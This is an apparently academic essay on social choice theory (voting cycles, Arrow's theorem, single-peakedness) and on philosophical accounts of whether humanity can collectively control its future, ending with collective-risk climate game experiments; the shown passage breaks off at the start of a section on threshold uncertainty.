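People often disagree about which option is best rather than about what is true. In *Can there be a global demos?*, List and Koenig-Archibugi (2009) imagine the world's population choosing among three climate policies: all countries cut their emissions (*x*), only rich countries do (*y*), or none do (*z*). The population divides into three equal-sized blocs.

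| Bloc | Might include | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Many Europeans | *x* | *y* | *z* |
| 2 | Some of the world's poor | *y* | *z* | *x* |
| 3 | Conservative climate sceptics | *z* | *x* | *y* |

Blocs 1 and 3 prefer *x* to *y*, blocs 1 and 2 prefer *y* to *z*, and blocs 2 and 3 prefer *z* to *x*, so each policy loses to another by two to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern, called a majority cycle, in 1785. An option that beats every other in a one-on-one vote is called a Condorcet winner after him, and here there isn't one. Suppose the world votes on two policies and then puts the winner up against the third. If it starts with *x* against *y*, *z* wins in the end; if it starts with *y* against *z*, *x* wins; and if it starts with *x* against *z*, *y* wins. As with the judges, whoever sets the order can choose the result without changing anyone's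 mind.

Requiring bigger majorities makes voting cycles rarer, but they can still occur. Suppose five equal blocs rank five options, and each bloc's ranking is the previous bloc's with the top option moved to the bottom. Every option then loses to another by 80 per cent to 20.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty isn't limited to majority voting. Suppose a finite number of voters, at least two, each rank the same three or more options, and a rule turns every possible combination of their rankings into a single group ranking. Arrow's theorem is that no such rule can meet all of the following conditions. The group ranking must compare every pair of options and be transitive, which means that if the group puts *x* above *y* and *y* above *z*, it also puts *x* above *z*. If every voter prefers one option to another, the group must too. How the group ranks two options must depend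 only on how the voters rank those two. Finally, no voter can be a dictator, someone whose preferences always become the group's whatever everyone else wants.

Excluding a dictator is a much weaker demand than the anonymity in List and Pettit's theorem, because it still allows some people far more say than others. The condition about pairs, known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives, plays much the same role as systematicity does for judgments, and it is the condition critics question most often. Majority voting satisfies it but can produce cycles. The Borda count, which gives an option points according to its place in each voter's ranking, never produces cycles but violates the condition. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) gives an example in which 60 per cent of voters rank A first, B second and C third, while 40 per cent rank B first, C second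 and A third. With two points for a first place and one for a second, every hundred voters give B 140 points and A 120. B wins, although most voters prefer A, but if C drops out, A wins. Someone who wanted B to win would therefore have a motive to nominate C, even though C has no chance of winning.

A defender of the Borda count can answer that C's position is some evidence of how strongly people feel. The 40 per cent put A last, whereas the 60 per cent put B second, and perhaps a group should take that into account. But people rank options without saying how far apart they are, so the inference is shaky, and the result still depends on which extra options happen to be on the ballot.

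Ingham (2013), in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, considers how a government that tries to do what its citizens want should respond to their preferences. Any complete account, including one for cases with no Condorcet winner, must allow the government to do at least one of three awkward things: treat some citizens as counting for more than others, sometimes choose a policy when everyone prefers another, or sometimes switch from one policy to another after the first has gained support against the second.

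### One dimension and several

Arrow required a rule that works for every combination of preferences, but real preferences usually have some pattern. In 1948 Duncan Black described a pattern that rules out cycles. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged along a line, such as tax rates from low to high, so that each voter has a favourite and likes other options less the further they lie from it on either side. Black proved that majority preferences then contain no cycle, and that the favourite of the median voter, who has half the other voters on each side, beats or ties with every alternative.

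No such line fits the rankings of the three climate blocs. With three options, single-peakedness means that nobody ranks the middle option last, but each of the three policies is some bloc's last choice. If the sceptics ranked *y* second instead of *x*, perhaps because they preferred that fewer countries cut emissions, the line *x*, *y*, *z* would fit all three blocs, even though they would still favour different policies. Policy *y* would then beat each of the others by two to one.

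A similar condition works for judgments. Suppose an odd number of members can stand in a row so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all at one end and those who reject it are all at the other. The person in the middle is then always in the majority, so the group's judgments match that person's and are consistent because that person's are. List and Pettit discuss this as a way of relaxing universal domain. The three judges can't form such a row, because the one in the middle would have to be in the majority on all three propositions, and each judge is in the majority on only two.

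Most large political questions involve more than one dimension. A climate agreement might have to settle both how deeply to cut emissions and how much rich countries should pay poor ones. The possible packages can be drawn as points on a map. Suppose three equal blocs have favourite packages that form a triangle, and each bloc prefers packages closer to its own favourite. No package lies on all three of the lines through pairs of favourites, so any package misses at least one. Moving it straight towards that line brings it closer to both favourites on the line, so two of the three blocs will vote for the change. The same argument applies to the new package, so a majority will vote to change that too.

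In 1967 Charles Plott showed that a package can survive every majority challenge only if the voters' favourites are balanced around it. Roughly, for each person who wants to move it in one direction, another must want to move it in exactly the opposite direction. This is extremely unlikely in a large population, and a tiny change in one person's preferences can destroy the balance. Ingham compares the situation to trade. If I care mostly about emissions and you care mostly about money, we can each give way on what matters less to us and form a majority for something we both like better. More dimensions make more such deals possible.

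Richard McKelvey showed in the late 1970s that, without Plott's balance, majority voting can cycle through every possible package. If voters always choose whichever of two packages they prefer, someone who controls the agenda could lead them from any package to any other through a series of majority votes. The final package could even be one that every voter likes less than the first.

### Whether the popular will is empty

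In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker argued from these results that populism fails "merely because it is empty". By populism he meant the view that what the people want should be law, and that they are free when it is. If a majority would always prefer something else, he reasoned, there is nothing that the people want. Even without a cycle, different reasonable ways of counting the same votes may produce different winners, as the Borda example shows. Riker still favoured elections, but only as an "intermittent, sometimes random, even perverse, popular veto" that lets voters remove officials.

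If Riker is right, it makes little sense to say that humanity should control its future, because a population with no collective will doesn't seek anything.

Gerry Mackie replied in *Democracy Defended* (2003) that cycles are possible but rare. Much of the fear of cycles came from the impartial culture model, in which each voter is equally likely to hold any possible ranking. With three options and a very large electorate, the model gives a cycle about 8.8 per cent of the time, and with seven options there is no Condorcet winner in up to 37 per cent of cases. But in this model every contest between two options is very nearly a tie, and in a large electorate a small lean towards one option is enough to settle the contest. Even a slight departure from the model can therefore make cycles much less likely, as List and Koenig-Archibugi point out.

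For a long time there was too little evidence to tell how much voting cycles matter in practice. *Estimating the Probability of a Voting Cycle* (Song, 2021) reports that a 2014 review by Adrian van Deemen found only 47 empirical studies, covering 265 elections between 1955 and 2010, and concluded that the question was still unsettled. Most elections record only each voter's first choice, which isn't enough to work out which option a majority prefers in every pair.

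Surveys and ranked ballots have since made much larger counts possible. Song used German polls from 1977 to 2019 in which people scored politicians from −5 to 5, and checked every set of three politicians. Cycles appeared in 206 of the 181,579 sets, about one in 881. Barbaro and Kurella used surveys taken after 253 national elections in 59 countries, in which more than 420,000 people rated parties and candidates. They found one apparent cycle at the top, in Peru's 2011 presidential election, and it disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters.

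Cycles sometimes occur in large electorates. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting*, found one in a poll on whom Danes preferred as prime minister.

Voters don't need to fit Black's pattern perfectly for cycles to be rare. In the Dutch election of 2017, the centrist party D66 narrowly beat the conservative VVD, by 342 respondents to 327, and the VVD narrowly beat the Greens, by 376 to 368. A cycle would have required both results to be reversed. The only respondents who favoured both reversals were those who ranked the Greens first, the VVD second and D66 last, and only 50 of the 938 respondents put the centrist party last in this way. Barbaro and Kurella also found that most elections needed two or three dimensions to describe how people rated the parties, so cycles can be rare even when politics is not only a matter of left and right.

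Condorcet winners are less common outside political elections. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) report that all but 2 of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States had one, as did 1,056 of 1,070 council elections in Scotland, but only about 74 per cent of 22,309 internet polls did. Some of the contests without a winner may have had ties. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) distinguishes ties from cycles in rankings of cities. Only 37 per cent of these had an outright winner, and in another 28 per cent some city lost to no other but tied with at least one. In the remaining 35 per cent every city lost to some other city, so there was a cycle. Unlike parties, cities have no order along a line that people share.

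The number of options also affects how often a Condorcet winner exists. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) describes simulations with 15 voters and a more realistic pattern of preferences, in which there was a Condorcet winner 98 per cent of the time with three options but only 59 per cent with fifty.

Ingham objects that Mackie confuses two things called cycles. One is a pattern of preferences, in which majorities prefer *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. The other is a sequence of votes, in which a group adopts *x*, replaces it with *z*, then with *y*, and returns to *x*. The pattern can exist without the sequence, because a group may vote only once, or its members may be tired or expect the next change to be worse for them. Mackie cited laboratory experiments in which committees settled on a decision instead of cycling, and took them to refute Plott and McKelvey. But the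 experimenters had given the participants preferences with no Condorcet winner, to see what committees would do, so whatever a committee settled on, a majority still preferred something else.

This objection is correct, and it also limits what the newer counts can show. They cover choices from short lists of parties or candidates, whereas the theorems of Plott and McKelvey are about choices that can vary continuously along several dimensions, such as budgets. Ingham borrows Ian Shapiro's example of three people dividing a dollar by majority vote. Any division gives something to at least one of them, and the other two can vote to take it and share it. There is therefore no Condorcet winner, and we can establish this without a survey. Many of the decisions humanity would have to make together, such as who should cut emissions and who should pay, are more like dividing the dollar than choosing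 among a few parties.

Some theorists hope that discussion will align people's preferences. Ingham is doubtful, because people would have to agree that only one dimension matters, and agreeing on two or more does not help. In an experiment by Cynthia Farrar and colleagues, discussion brought preferences closer to a single dimension, but those preferences already had a Condorcet winner before the discussion, so the experiment could not show that discussion can eliminate a cycle.

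None of these studies measured the preferences of the world as a whole. In each of the 253 elections, one country chose among its own parties, which had usually spent years competing along lines that its voters understood. The low rate of cycles within these 59 countries is encouraging, but we can't infer from it how often cycles would occur if everyone in those countries had to choose together.

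### How much the theorems rule out

The theorems rule out one account of group minds, in which the group believes and wants whatever most of its members do on each question. Such a group would contradict itself whenever its members' views fell into certain patterns, and it couldn't count on avoiding those patterns. If "what humanity wants" means whatever most people would say to each question separately, those wants may be inconsistent.

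The theorems don't show that large groups cannot be agents. They also apply to courts, companies and states, which still act as agents by ranking some questions above others, delegating decisions or revisiting earlier votes, though this sometimes means overriding a majority.

Riker's word "empty" is also too strong. Suppose the climate example had a fourth policy, under which every country doubles its emissions, and all three blocs ranked it last. The cycle among *x*, *y* and *z* would remain, so there would still be no answer to which policy the world wants most. But the world clearly would not want emissions to double. A population with no collective first choice may still be unanimous in rejecting an option. Ingham goes further and argues that people can control what is decided without having a collective will at all.

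## What it means for many people to control an outcome

A driver controls a car by turning the wheel, and the car goes where she wants. In an electorate of forty million, the voters want different outcomes, and almost any one of them could stay at home without changing which government is elected. If such a population controls anything, it does so in a different sense from the driver, and philosophers disagree about what that sense is. Some of the proposed senses don't require the population to be a group agent, so humanity might have control in one of them even though it is not an agent.

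### Influence, direction and the condominium

Philip Pettit set out three ways of understanding popular control in *Three Conceptions of Democratic Control* (2008). The weakest, causal influence, requires only that people's attitudes make a difference to what the government does. If a spiteful government polled its citizens every month and did the opposite of what they wanted, its actions would depend completely on their wishes, but they would not control it. Influence may also lack direction. *Theorems and Models in Political Theory* (Ingham 2015) discusses Pettit's example of someone who waves their arms in the middle of a crossroads and influences the traffic by causing chaos. A police officer signalling from the same spot controls the traffic, because the signals impose a pattern on it.

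The strongest conception of control is intentional direction, in which the people form an intention and the government carries it out, much as a driver directs a car. This conception is too demanding, because only a group agent could have such an intention. Pettit thinks states are group agents, but a state gets its voice largely from its government. The electorate would therefore need a voice of its own to direct the government from outside.

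Institutional control lies between the two. Institutions make people's attitudes reliably push the government in a direction they accept, without anyone having to intend the overall result on behalf of the people. A market can work like this, as when competition between bakers keeps the price of bread close to what it costs to make, although no customer is trying to bring that about. Parties that compete for votes may likewise end up offering what voters want, as when two parties both move towards the median voter. Pettit rejects the market as a model for democracy and prefers the condominium, a block of flats whose owners share the roof, the stairs and the lift.

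The two models differ most in what happens to people who lose. A shopper who dislikes the popular brand can buy another, but a citizen has to live under whatever law passes. Parties that supply whatever wins can keep serving the same 60 per cent at the expense of the other 40, who have no grounds for objecting because the policy is justified only by the fact that more people wanted it. In a condominium, the committee has to defend its decisions with considerations that every owner treats as relevant. It can cite a leaking roof, but not the chair's wish for a bigger balcony. The owners may still disagree about whether to mend the roof this year, but some proposals drop out because nobody can defend them in this way.

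Pettit later developed the idea for whole states in *On the People's Terms*. As citizens argue in terms that they all treat as relevant, they build up shared norms, even if their parties agree on little else. The government must drop any policy that violates these norms, and its method of choosing among the remaining policies must comply with them too. The owners might let their committee choose between two good roofers by tossing a coin, but not by picking the chair's cousin. Pettit values popular control because he thinks it stops the state from dominating its citizens, although critics argue that such control is itself a form of domination.

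In notes for a lecture, Pettit (2024) adds that citizens should control both the constitution, through the procedure for amending it, and the government's day-to-day conduct. Control over the constitution gives them some derived control over whatever it imposes. Citizens may also exercise control at arm's length, or merely have it on standby. An owner has control on standby if she never attends meetings because the committee does what she would want, but would turn up and object if it didn't.

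Ingham argues that the condominium delivers less than Pettit promises. Pettit's theory requires a direction of policy that everyone willing to live on equal terms with others is actually disposed to accept, but his model ensures only that the government violates no norm that everyone accepts. Someone who believes, with John Rawls, that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off may find the last forty years of American policy unacceptable. Since many Americans reject Rawls's principle, the policy could still comply with every norm that all Americans share. In the extreme case, every citizen could find a policy unacceptable, each because of a norm that some others reject, and the government could still adopt it without violating any shared norm.

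Ingham also shows that a government under this kind of control can respond to a change of mind by moving in the opposite direction. His example is about distributive justice, but a condominium with two owners and a manager works equally well. The manager can charge for a new roof by floor area, in equal shares, or to the top floor alone. His first choice is to charge the top floor alone, and his last is equal shares. Both owners accept that everyone must pay something, which rules out his first choice. Only the second owner also thinks that everyone should pay the same, so that norm doesn't bind the manager. He charges by floor area, and the second owner objects.

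Now suppose she gives up both of her earlier norms and comes to believe that payment should follow floor area, which is the manager's current policy. The owners then no longer share any norm against charging the top floor alone, so the manager does that instead. Her change of mind in favor of the policy has led the manager to drop it. Ingham proves that popular control, as Pettit models it, implies either that the government sometimes responds perversely in this way or that one citizen's norms alone determine what it does.

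The example works only because she drops the norm that everyone must pay something, even though charging by floor area implies it. If people who accept a strict norm also accept whatever follows from it, the owners still share the weaker norm and the top floor is safe. But then a norm that everyone accepts must permit every option that any one person finds acceptable, so the shared norms exclude only what nobody accepts. That may be a useful limit on a manager with two owners, but among eight billion people, somebody will accept almost anything. Pettit sets aside zealots who insist on special treatment, which would narrow the range of permitted options, but someone would then have to decide who counts as a zealot.

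### Abilities without decisions

Humanity as a whole has no institutions like a condominium's committee and rules. Collins argues in *Abilities and Obligations* that even unorganised groups have abilities. If Hannah can play the piano and Jane can play the flute, then the two of them can play a duet, even if they have never met. A mob that gathers spontaneously, with members who came for different reasons, may be able to storm the US Capitol, though no member could do so alone. Similarly, buyers and sellers can bring milk to a standard price, and humanity can make the Earth uninhabitable.

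Collins argues that these group abilities are more than individual abilities added together, for three reasons. First, the result depends on how the individual parts fit together. The mob gets in only if its members act at roughly the same time, and none of them can ensure that the others do. Second, the same group ability can rest on many different sets of individual abilities. If one person can no longer afford to fly and another learns to cut down trees, humanity can still ruin the planet. Third, saying that the participants in the market were able to standardise the price gives a more unified explanation than listing who bought which pint.

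Volcanoes can also make places uninhabitable, but they have no abilities in Collins's sense, because those come from intentional behaviour. A gap through a forest may exist because the trees happened to grow that way or because thousands of people walked the same line over the years. The second kind of gap, like the swimmers' path through the reeds, results from human agency, even though nobody set out to make it.

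On her definition, an unorganised group can produce an outcome if each member can do their part in a pattern of group behaviour that would robustly secure it. The word "robustly" excludes flukes. Fifty philosophers can all throw darts at a board, but they lack the ability to hit fifty bull's eyes, because at least one would usually miss. The definition also allows for degrees, so the East Germans of 1989 may have been more able to bring down the Berlin Wall than those of 1969.

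The members don't have to know they are contributing, or be at all likely to contribute. Everyone on Earth who can touch their nose could touch it at four o'clock next Tuesday. They won't, but only because they have no reason to. Collins thinks this matters politically because it prevents people from claiming they can't do something when they merely lack the will.

Humanity is therefore probably able to halt global warming, but Collins denies that it has an obligation to do so. Obligations exist to guide decisions. Demanding that someone meet an obligation, or advising them about it, presupposes that they can decide what to do. We make demands of adults, companies and states, but not of babies or volcanoes. Collins argues that an unorganised group can't bear obligations because it can't decide anything.

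If every human being decided to stop global warming, there would be eight billion decisions, and each person would have the final say only over their own. People who argued on an internet forum until they all agreed would also each have made their own decision, even if others had persuaded them. For a majority to be enough for humanity to have decided, humanity would need a rule to that effect. On Collins's view, a group with such a rule is already committed to a single point of view, which makes it an agent.

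Conditional commitments of the form "I will if you will" are a harder case. The philosopher David Velleman argued that when two people exchange such statements about going for a walk, they together settle what both of them will do. Collins replies that two people's decisions can jointly cause something without being one decision. A driver may decide to turn left if the car in front does, but the two drivers haven't made a group decision. She accepts that Velleman's walkers differ from the drivers, because the walkers make their statements publicly and one replies to the other, but she still considers their exchange only a series of communications rather than a group decision.

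That answer is more convincing for a large population than for the two walkers, who would naturally say they had decided to go. If eight billion people each promised to cut their emissions provided that enough others did, somebody would have to keep count, and a body everyone trusted to do so would be the beginning of an organisation.

Other philosophers think humanity can still have obligations. Bill Wringe argues that the bearer of an obligation need not be the one to whom it is addressed. Humanity could bear the obligation to stop global warming, while the obligation is addressed to the individuals who can act on it. Gunnar Björnsson holds that people can share an obligation because each of them can respond to it, even if the group has no motivation beyond theirs. Collins objects that the demand is too large for the individuals who would have to act on it. If aliens used a giant loudspeaker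 to order everyone to halt climate change, any one listener would feel that the aliens had overestimated her powers.

The listener could reply that she will do her part, which seems to be what Wringe and Björnsson need. But many patterns of behaviour would halt global warming, some with fewer flights, others with fewer cattle or more nuclear reactors, and her part depends on which pattern everyone else follows. Having so many options makes humanity's ability very secure, but it also makes it hard for anyone to work out what to do. Anne Schwenkenbecher, who defends joint obligations in simple cases, concedes that obligations to address problems such as world poverty will often be collective "only in a very weak sense". The collective problem helps to determine what each person ought to do, but the resulting obligations belong to individuals. She and Collins are close to agreement on large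 problems.

Collins does not discuss whether humanity controls its future, but her two conclusions bear on this. By her definition, humanity is probably able both to keep the Earth habitable and to ruin it. If it cannot make decisions, it cannot choose which of these abilities to use. A group in that position has great influence in both directions but cannot reliably move the outcome towards what it seeks. "Humanity could stop this" may therefore be true of a danger that humanity does not control. This inference assumes that control requires decisions. Institutional control does not require the *people* to make a single decision, but somebody in the institution still has to, as the condominium's committee does.

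### Many majorities without one will

People usually count a government as being under popular control if it does what most citizens want. Spain supported the American invasion of Iraq even though a large majority of Spaniards opposed it, which looks like a failure of control. But in a majority cycle, the government will go against some majority whatever it does. Ingham gives the example of a country at war that can escalate, carry on as before or pull out. Suppose its citizens divide into three equal blocs.

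| Bloc | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | Escalate | Pull out | Carry on |
| Doves | Pull out | Carry on | Escalate |
| Centrists | Carry on | Escalate | Pull out |

As with the three climate policies, each option loses to another by two to one.

Riker used such cases against rule by the people, but Ingham, who presents this example in a 2013 paper, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Citizens who vote on the war themselves still decide what happens, whatever the pattern of their preferences. The difficulty arises when an official acts on their behalf, because it is unclear what responding to the majority would mean. If there is no good answer, the lack of a popular will counts against the limited democracy Riker favoured and in favour of referendums and popular assemblies.

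Ingham (2016), in *Social Choice and Popular Control*, gives a formal account of how majorities can have control in a representative government even when every policy loses to some other policy. His book *Rule by Multiple Majorities* (2019) argues that several overlapping majorities can have control at the same time. This is possible when a group's control depends on what would happen if its members agreed.

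On a simple definition, a group *G* controls the choice from a set of options *X* if, for every option *x* in *X*, the outcome would be *x* whenever every member of *G* ranked *x* first, whatever anyone else wanted. Suppose that the government must adopt any policy that more than half of the citizens rank first, and may otherwise do as it likes. Every majority then controls the choice of policy. Two majorities can never make conflicting demands, because at least one person belongs to both, and that person can rank only one policy first.

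In the war example, no policy is the first choice of more than a third of the citizens, so the government is free to escalate. The doves and centrists together form a majority, and all of them would rather carry on than escalate. They still have control in this sense, because the government would have had to carry on if both blocs had ranked that first. The same is true of the other two pairs of blocs, so three overlapping majorities control the war policy, although there is no single policy that the people want.

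People can also share this kind of control equally. Nine people can form 256 different majorities, and each person belongs to 163 of them.

The majorities here cannot all have a stronger kind of control, under which the government could never choose a policy if every member of some majority preferred the same alternative. The all-or-nothing bloc and the centrists would rule out pulling out, the all-or-nothing bloc and the doves would rule out carrying on, and the doves and the centrists would rule out escalating, which would leave the government no policy to choose. The majorities can all have the weaker kind of control, but it leaves officials free to choose whenever the citizens are divided, so an official who wants to escalate has a reason to keep them divided.

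The 2016 article tests the theory in a hard case, a simple game-theoretic model in which officials only redistribute wealth. Some majority always prefers a different division, as when three people divide a dollar. Ingham shows that majorities can still exercise control in his sense.

Even this kind of control needs institutions that would give a majority its way. Many states have them, at least for some questions, but the world does not. More than half of the world's people live in countries without nuclear weapons. Even if all of them wanted above everything else to abolish those weapons, the nine nuclear-armed governments could ignore them.

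### Joint authorship

A population could get good government without governing itself. In *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, Adam Lovett and Jake Zuehl imagine that a reliable deity creates an algorithm that produces perfectly just laws based on the state of a society. A country replaces its legislature with the algorithm. Its laws improve, and nobody has power over anybody else, since everyone is equally powerless. They accept that an unjust society would have weighty reasons to make the change, but think something valuable would be lost. They see the same loss when a rigid constitution binds people to the choices of the dead.

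Lovett and Zuehl explain the loss by comparing it with private life. A lottery might assign someone a partner and a career as good as any they would have picked, but most people would still rather choose. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they call this being the author of one's own life. A person is the author of their life only if their aims help to cause it as well as match it. Similarly, citizens are joint authors of their laws if their joint intentions shape the laws and the laws express those intentions.

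The obvious objection is that a vote is nothing like a private choice, because a voter doesn't control what the group decides. Lovett and Zuehl agree that no citizen is the sole author of the law, but they reply that sole authorship is the wrong standard because self-government is essentially something people do together. A violinist in a string quartet doesn't control the whole performance, but it is still partly hers.

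Joint authorship lies between the conceptions that Pettit rejected. It requires more than influence, because the citizens must share an intention, but it does not require a group agent, just as four people can share an intention to carry a boat without forming one. In one way it is more demanding than Pettit's own conception. For Pettit, the owner who stays at home because the committee is doing well still has control on standby, but Lovett and Zuehl hold that people who take no part in politics do not share in joint authorship, even if they could have taken part.

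They acknowledge that deep disagreement makes joint authorship harder, but argue that people who disagree can still achieve it to some degree, and that a population's large size is no barrier in principle. Someone who votes against a law might still share the intention to settle such matters together by voting. That would make her a joint author of the voting system more clearly than of the law, and a citizen who lost every vote might reasonably feel that she had little part in making the laws.

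Citizens' ignorance is a more serious difficulty. Many political scientists think that most citizens know very little about politics and distort the evidence to favour their own party. An autonomous choice requires some knowledge and rationality. A man who signs a contract in a language he can't read binds himself to it, but its terms hardly express his intentions. If voters are in a similar position, they can take part in every election and still get little of what makes self-government valuable, and making everyone equally ignorant would make things worse.

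Lovett and Zuehl treat this as support for their account, because it explains why ignorance seems to damage democracy even apart from any bad policies it causes. The explanation is plausible, but it implies that existing democracies may have little of the value Lovett and Zuehl describe. How little depends on how detailed the intentions have to be. A voter who can't name the defence minister may still know that she wants the war to end, and so may share authorship of the peace but not of the treaty's detailed terms.

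Most people do not take part in any procedure for making worldwide decisions, and there is little sign that eight billion people share an intention to govern themselves together. These are bigger obstacles to humanity's collective control than ignorance is. When states make worldwide decisions for people, some citizens may help determine their own government's position, but the subjects of a dictator do not.

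### Setting goals and reaching them

Chin and colleagues draw on engineering and management to describe control as setting goals and reliably reaching them. Their four conditions for control apply to anything from a lorry driver to a state.

Whoever holds control must be able to set goals and replace them. A tourist who meets heavy traffic on the way to the airport can change her route, then her flight and finally her destination. If she refuses to change even the route, she may lose the whole holiday. She can give up lesser goals to save greater ones only because she ranks her goals by importance. Chin and colleagues rank ideals highest, followed by strategic, tactical and operational goals.

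Control also requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, which can fail at any stage. A thermostat that reads the temperature once a year is useless however good the boiler is, and a drunk driver may see an obstacle clearly without deciding to avoid it. Deciding also requires a good model of the thing to be changed, including how it will react.

Capacity means that the holder of control has enough different responses to deal with whatever gets in the way. W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things), called this requisite variety. A heating system may keep a house warm in an ordinary winter but fail in a blizzard. A system also may not do everything it can. If the owner never lets the boiler run at full power, its extra capacity doesn't help.

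Finally, the goals of the parts must be sufficiently aligned with those of the whole. It matters to a delivery company whether a driver wants to arrive on time, but not whether he wants to learn the guitar. This condition can conflict with the need for capacity. Giving drivers more freedom helps the company cope with more surprises, but also gives them more ways to work against it. Strict rules keep drivers in line but make them less able to respond when a road is closed.

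This framework suits large groups because control doesn't require command over every part. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock without directing each sheep. But the shepherd is not part of the flock. If humanity controls its own future, that control must come from some arrangement among people themselves.

Chin and colleagues can say that humanity is in control, even though it has no seat of authority or explicit objectives, because they allow a group to have goals that nobody set for it. The field of mathematics, for example, has the goal of discovering mathematical truths, which an observer can infer from what mathematicians do. An observer who applied this method to humanity's behaviour over the past century would list longer lives as a goal, but might also list an unwelcome one, a hotter planet. To exclude the second, the observer would need evidence that humanity tries to correct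 its course when the planet warms. Mathematicians correct their course by rejecting false proofs, but humanity's corrections come from particular states, companies and people, while others push the opposite way.

One of their examples of lost control, a government in deadlock, counts against their view. Such a government still exists, and each of its members may know what they want, but it cannot set goals because no proposal gets enough votes. Humanity is in a similar position on most questions, and it also has no legislature in which to vote on proposals.

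They reply, in effect, that humanity sets its goals slowly, as ideas spread, and that this slowness may be an advantage. When plague struck the Roman Empire in the third century, Christians cared for the sick while many pagans abandoned them, and more people survived where they were cared for. On this account, Christianity spread because people saw that it set better goals for society. The example shows that a population's values can improve without anyone deciding that they should, but the same process can spread worse values.

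Chin and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Gauthier and colleagues with about 5,000 users of the social network X. Switching users from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one made their political attitudes more conservative, and the change persisted after they switched back. If a company can shift what people want by changing how it ranks posts, then a population needs some way to notice this and decide whether it approves, which it lacks if its goals simply emerge.

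Humanity has the sensing stage of the control loop, since scientists all over the world measure the climate and track diseases, but it lacks the deciding stage. Chin and colleagues give the ban on ozone-depleting chemicals as an example of a complete loop, though states made the decisions. They also describe wars as counterproductive things that humanity occasionally decides to do. But in a war, at least two groups pursue opposed goals, so humanity no more decides to fight than two drivers who collide jointly decide to wreck their cars.

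Their case is strongest on capacity. Humanity contains many peoples and institutions that do things differently and tend to fail for unrelated reasons, so a single shock is unlikely to bring down all of them. Chin and colleagues warn that AI may reduce this diversity, citing an estimate that by late 2025 three companies held 88 per cent of the market for business access to large language models. If many institutions rely on a few similar models, they may all make the same mistakes. But if humanity has no way of deciding how to use its capacity, it has only an ability in Collins's sense.

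Alignment can't support the claim either. The goals of states and companies often conflict, and unless humanity as a whole has goals, they have nothing to align with.

Humanity might still control particular outcomes without being in control generally. Chin and colleagues define being in control generally as being able to choose goals freely and reach them. They distinguish this from being in control of one particular goal, and a holder can control one goal but not another. If the decisions of states count as humanity's decisions, humanity might have been in control of the recovery of the ozone layer without being in control of its own future. Each goal needs its own arrangements for deciding and acting.

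Of these writers, only Chin and colleagues claim that humanity has largely been in control. The other verdicts in the table come from applying each account's conditions to humanity as it is now.

| Account | What it requires | Does humanity meet it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal influence (rejected by Pettit as too weak) | People's attitudes make a difference to the outcome | Yes |
| Intentional direction (rejected by Pettit as too strong) | The people are a group agent and others carry out its intentions | No |
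| Institutional control (Pettit) | Institutions hold decisions to norms that everyone accepts | No, though some states may come close |
| Ability plus decision (inferred from Collins) | The group can produce the outcome and can decide whether to | It has the ability but cannot decide |
| Multiple majorities (Ingham) | Overlapping majorities would each get their way if their members agreed | No, only within some states |
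| Joint authorship (Lovett and Zuehl) | Decisions express the joint intentions of people who take part and know enough | No |
| Setting and getting goals (Chin and colleagues) | Goals it can revise, a working control loop, enough capacity and aligned parts | Not in general; perhaps for single goals, if states act for it |

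## Experiments on groups that must decide together

Accounts of control differ, but most require a group to have some way of deciding. Experimenters can give some groups a decision procedure, withhold it from others, and see which groups get what their members want. The groups are small and the stakes are low, but these experiments isolate the effect of the procedure better than any comparison from the history of companies or states.

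### Paying to avoid a shared loss

In 2008, Manfred Milinski and colleagues published a game that imitates the prevention of dangerous climate change. Six players start with €40 each and play ten rounds. In every round each player pays €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, knowing what everyone paid in the round before. If the account reaches €120, half of all the money in the game, the players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, they risk losing what they have left, with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent depending on the group. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, the money from successful groups went towards a newspaper advertisement about the climate.

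If everyone pays €2 a round, the group just reaches the target and each player keeps €20. If nobody pays anything, each player keeps an average of €4 when the risk is 90 per cent, €20 when it is 50 per cent and €36 when it is 10 per cent. Failing may therefore be a sensible bet at 10 per cent, but it is plainly a mistake at 90 per cent. Even at 90 per cent, only about half the groups reached the target.

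Players contributed more when the risk was high, but *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* points out that most groups narrowly missed the target. This is the worst possible result, because the players have contributed nearly the full amount needed and are in as much danger as if they had contributed nothing.

As a group, these players had great influence over the outcome but did not control it. They had a common aim, enough money to achieve it and good information about one another, but no way to settle who would pay how much. Each player wanted the account to be full but would have liked the others to fill it.

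*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that groups did better when players could tell one another how they felt and how they expected things to turn out, even if they came from different cultures. The messages had no effect on real free riders, but they helped cooperative players keep contributing after the group had fallen behind.

*Resource heterogeneity* repeated the 90 per cent version and gave some groups unequal starting sums, from €20 to €60. This inequality led to an unjust division of the effort, so some members may have good reason to object even if the group reaches its target.

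Larger groups may also find the game harder, since the simulations in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* suggest that they start contributing only when the risk is higher. Milinski (2015), in *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, divided eighteen players into six "countries" of three. In such a game, a player can extort the others by paying too little, so that they must either make up the difference or probably lose everything.

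### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Milinski's players knew that €120 would be enough, but nobody knows so exactly how much warming the climate can withstand. This kind of uncertainty can change which choice is in a person's own interest.

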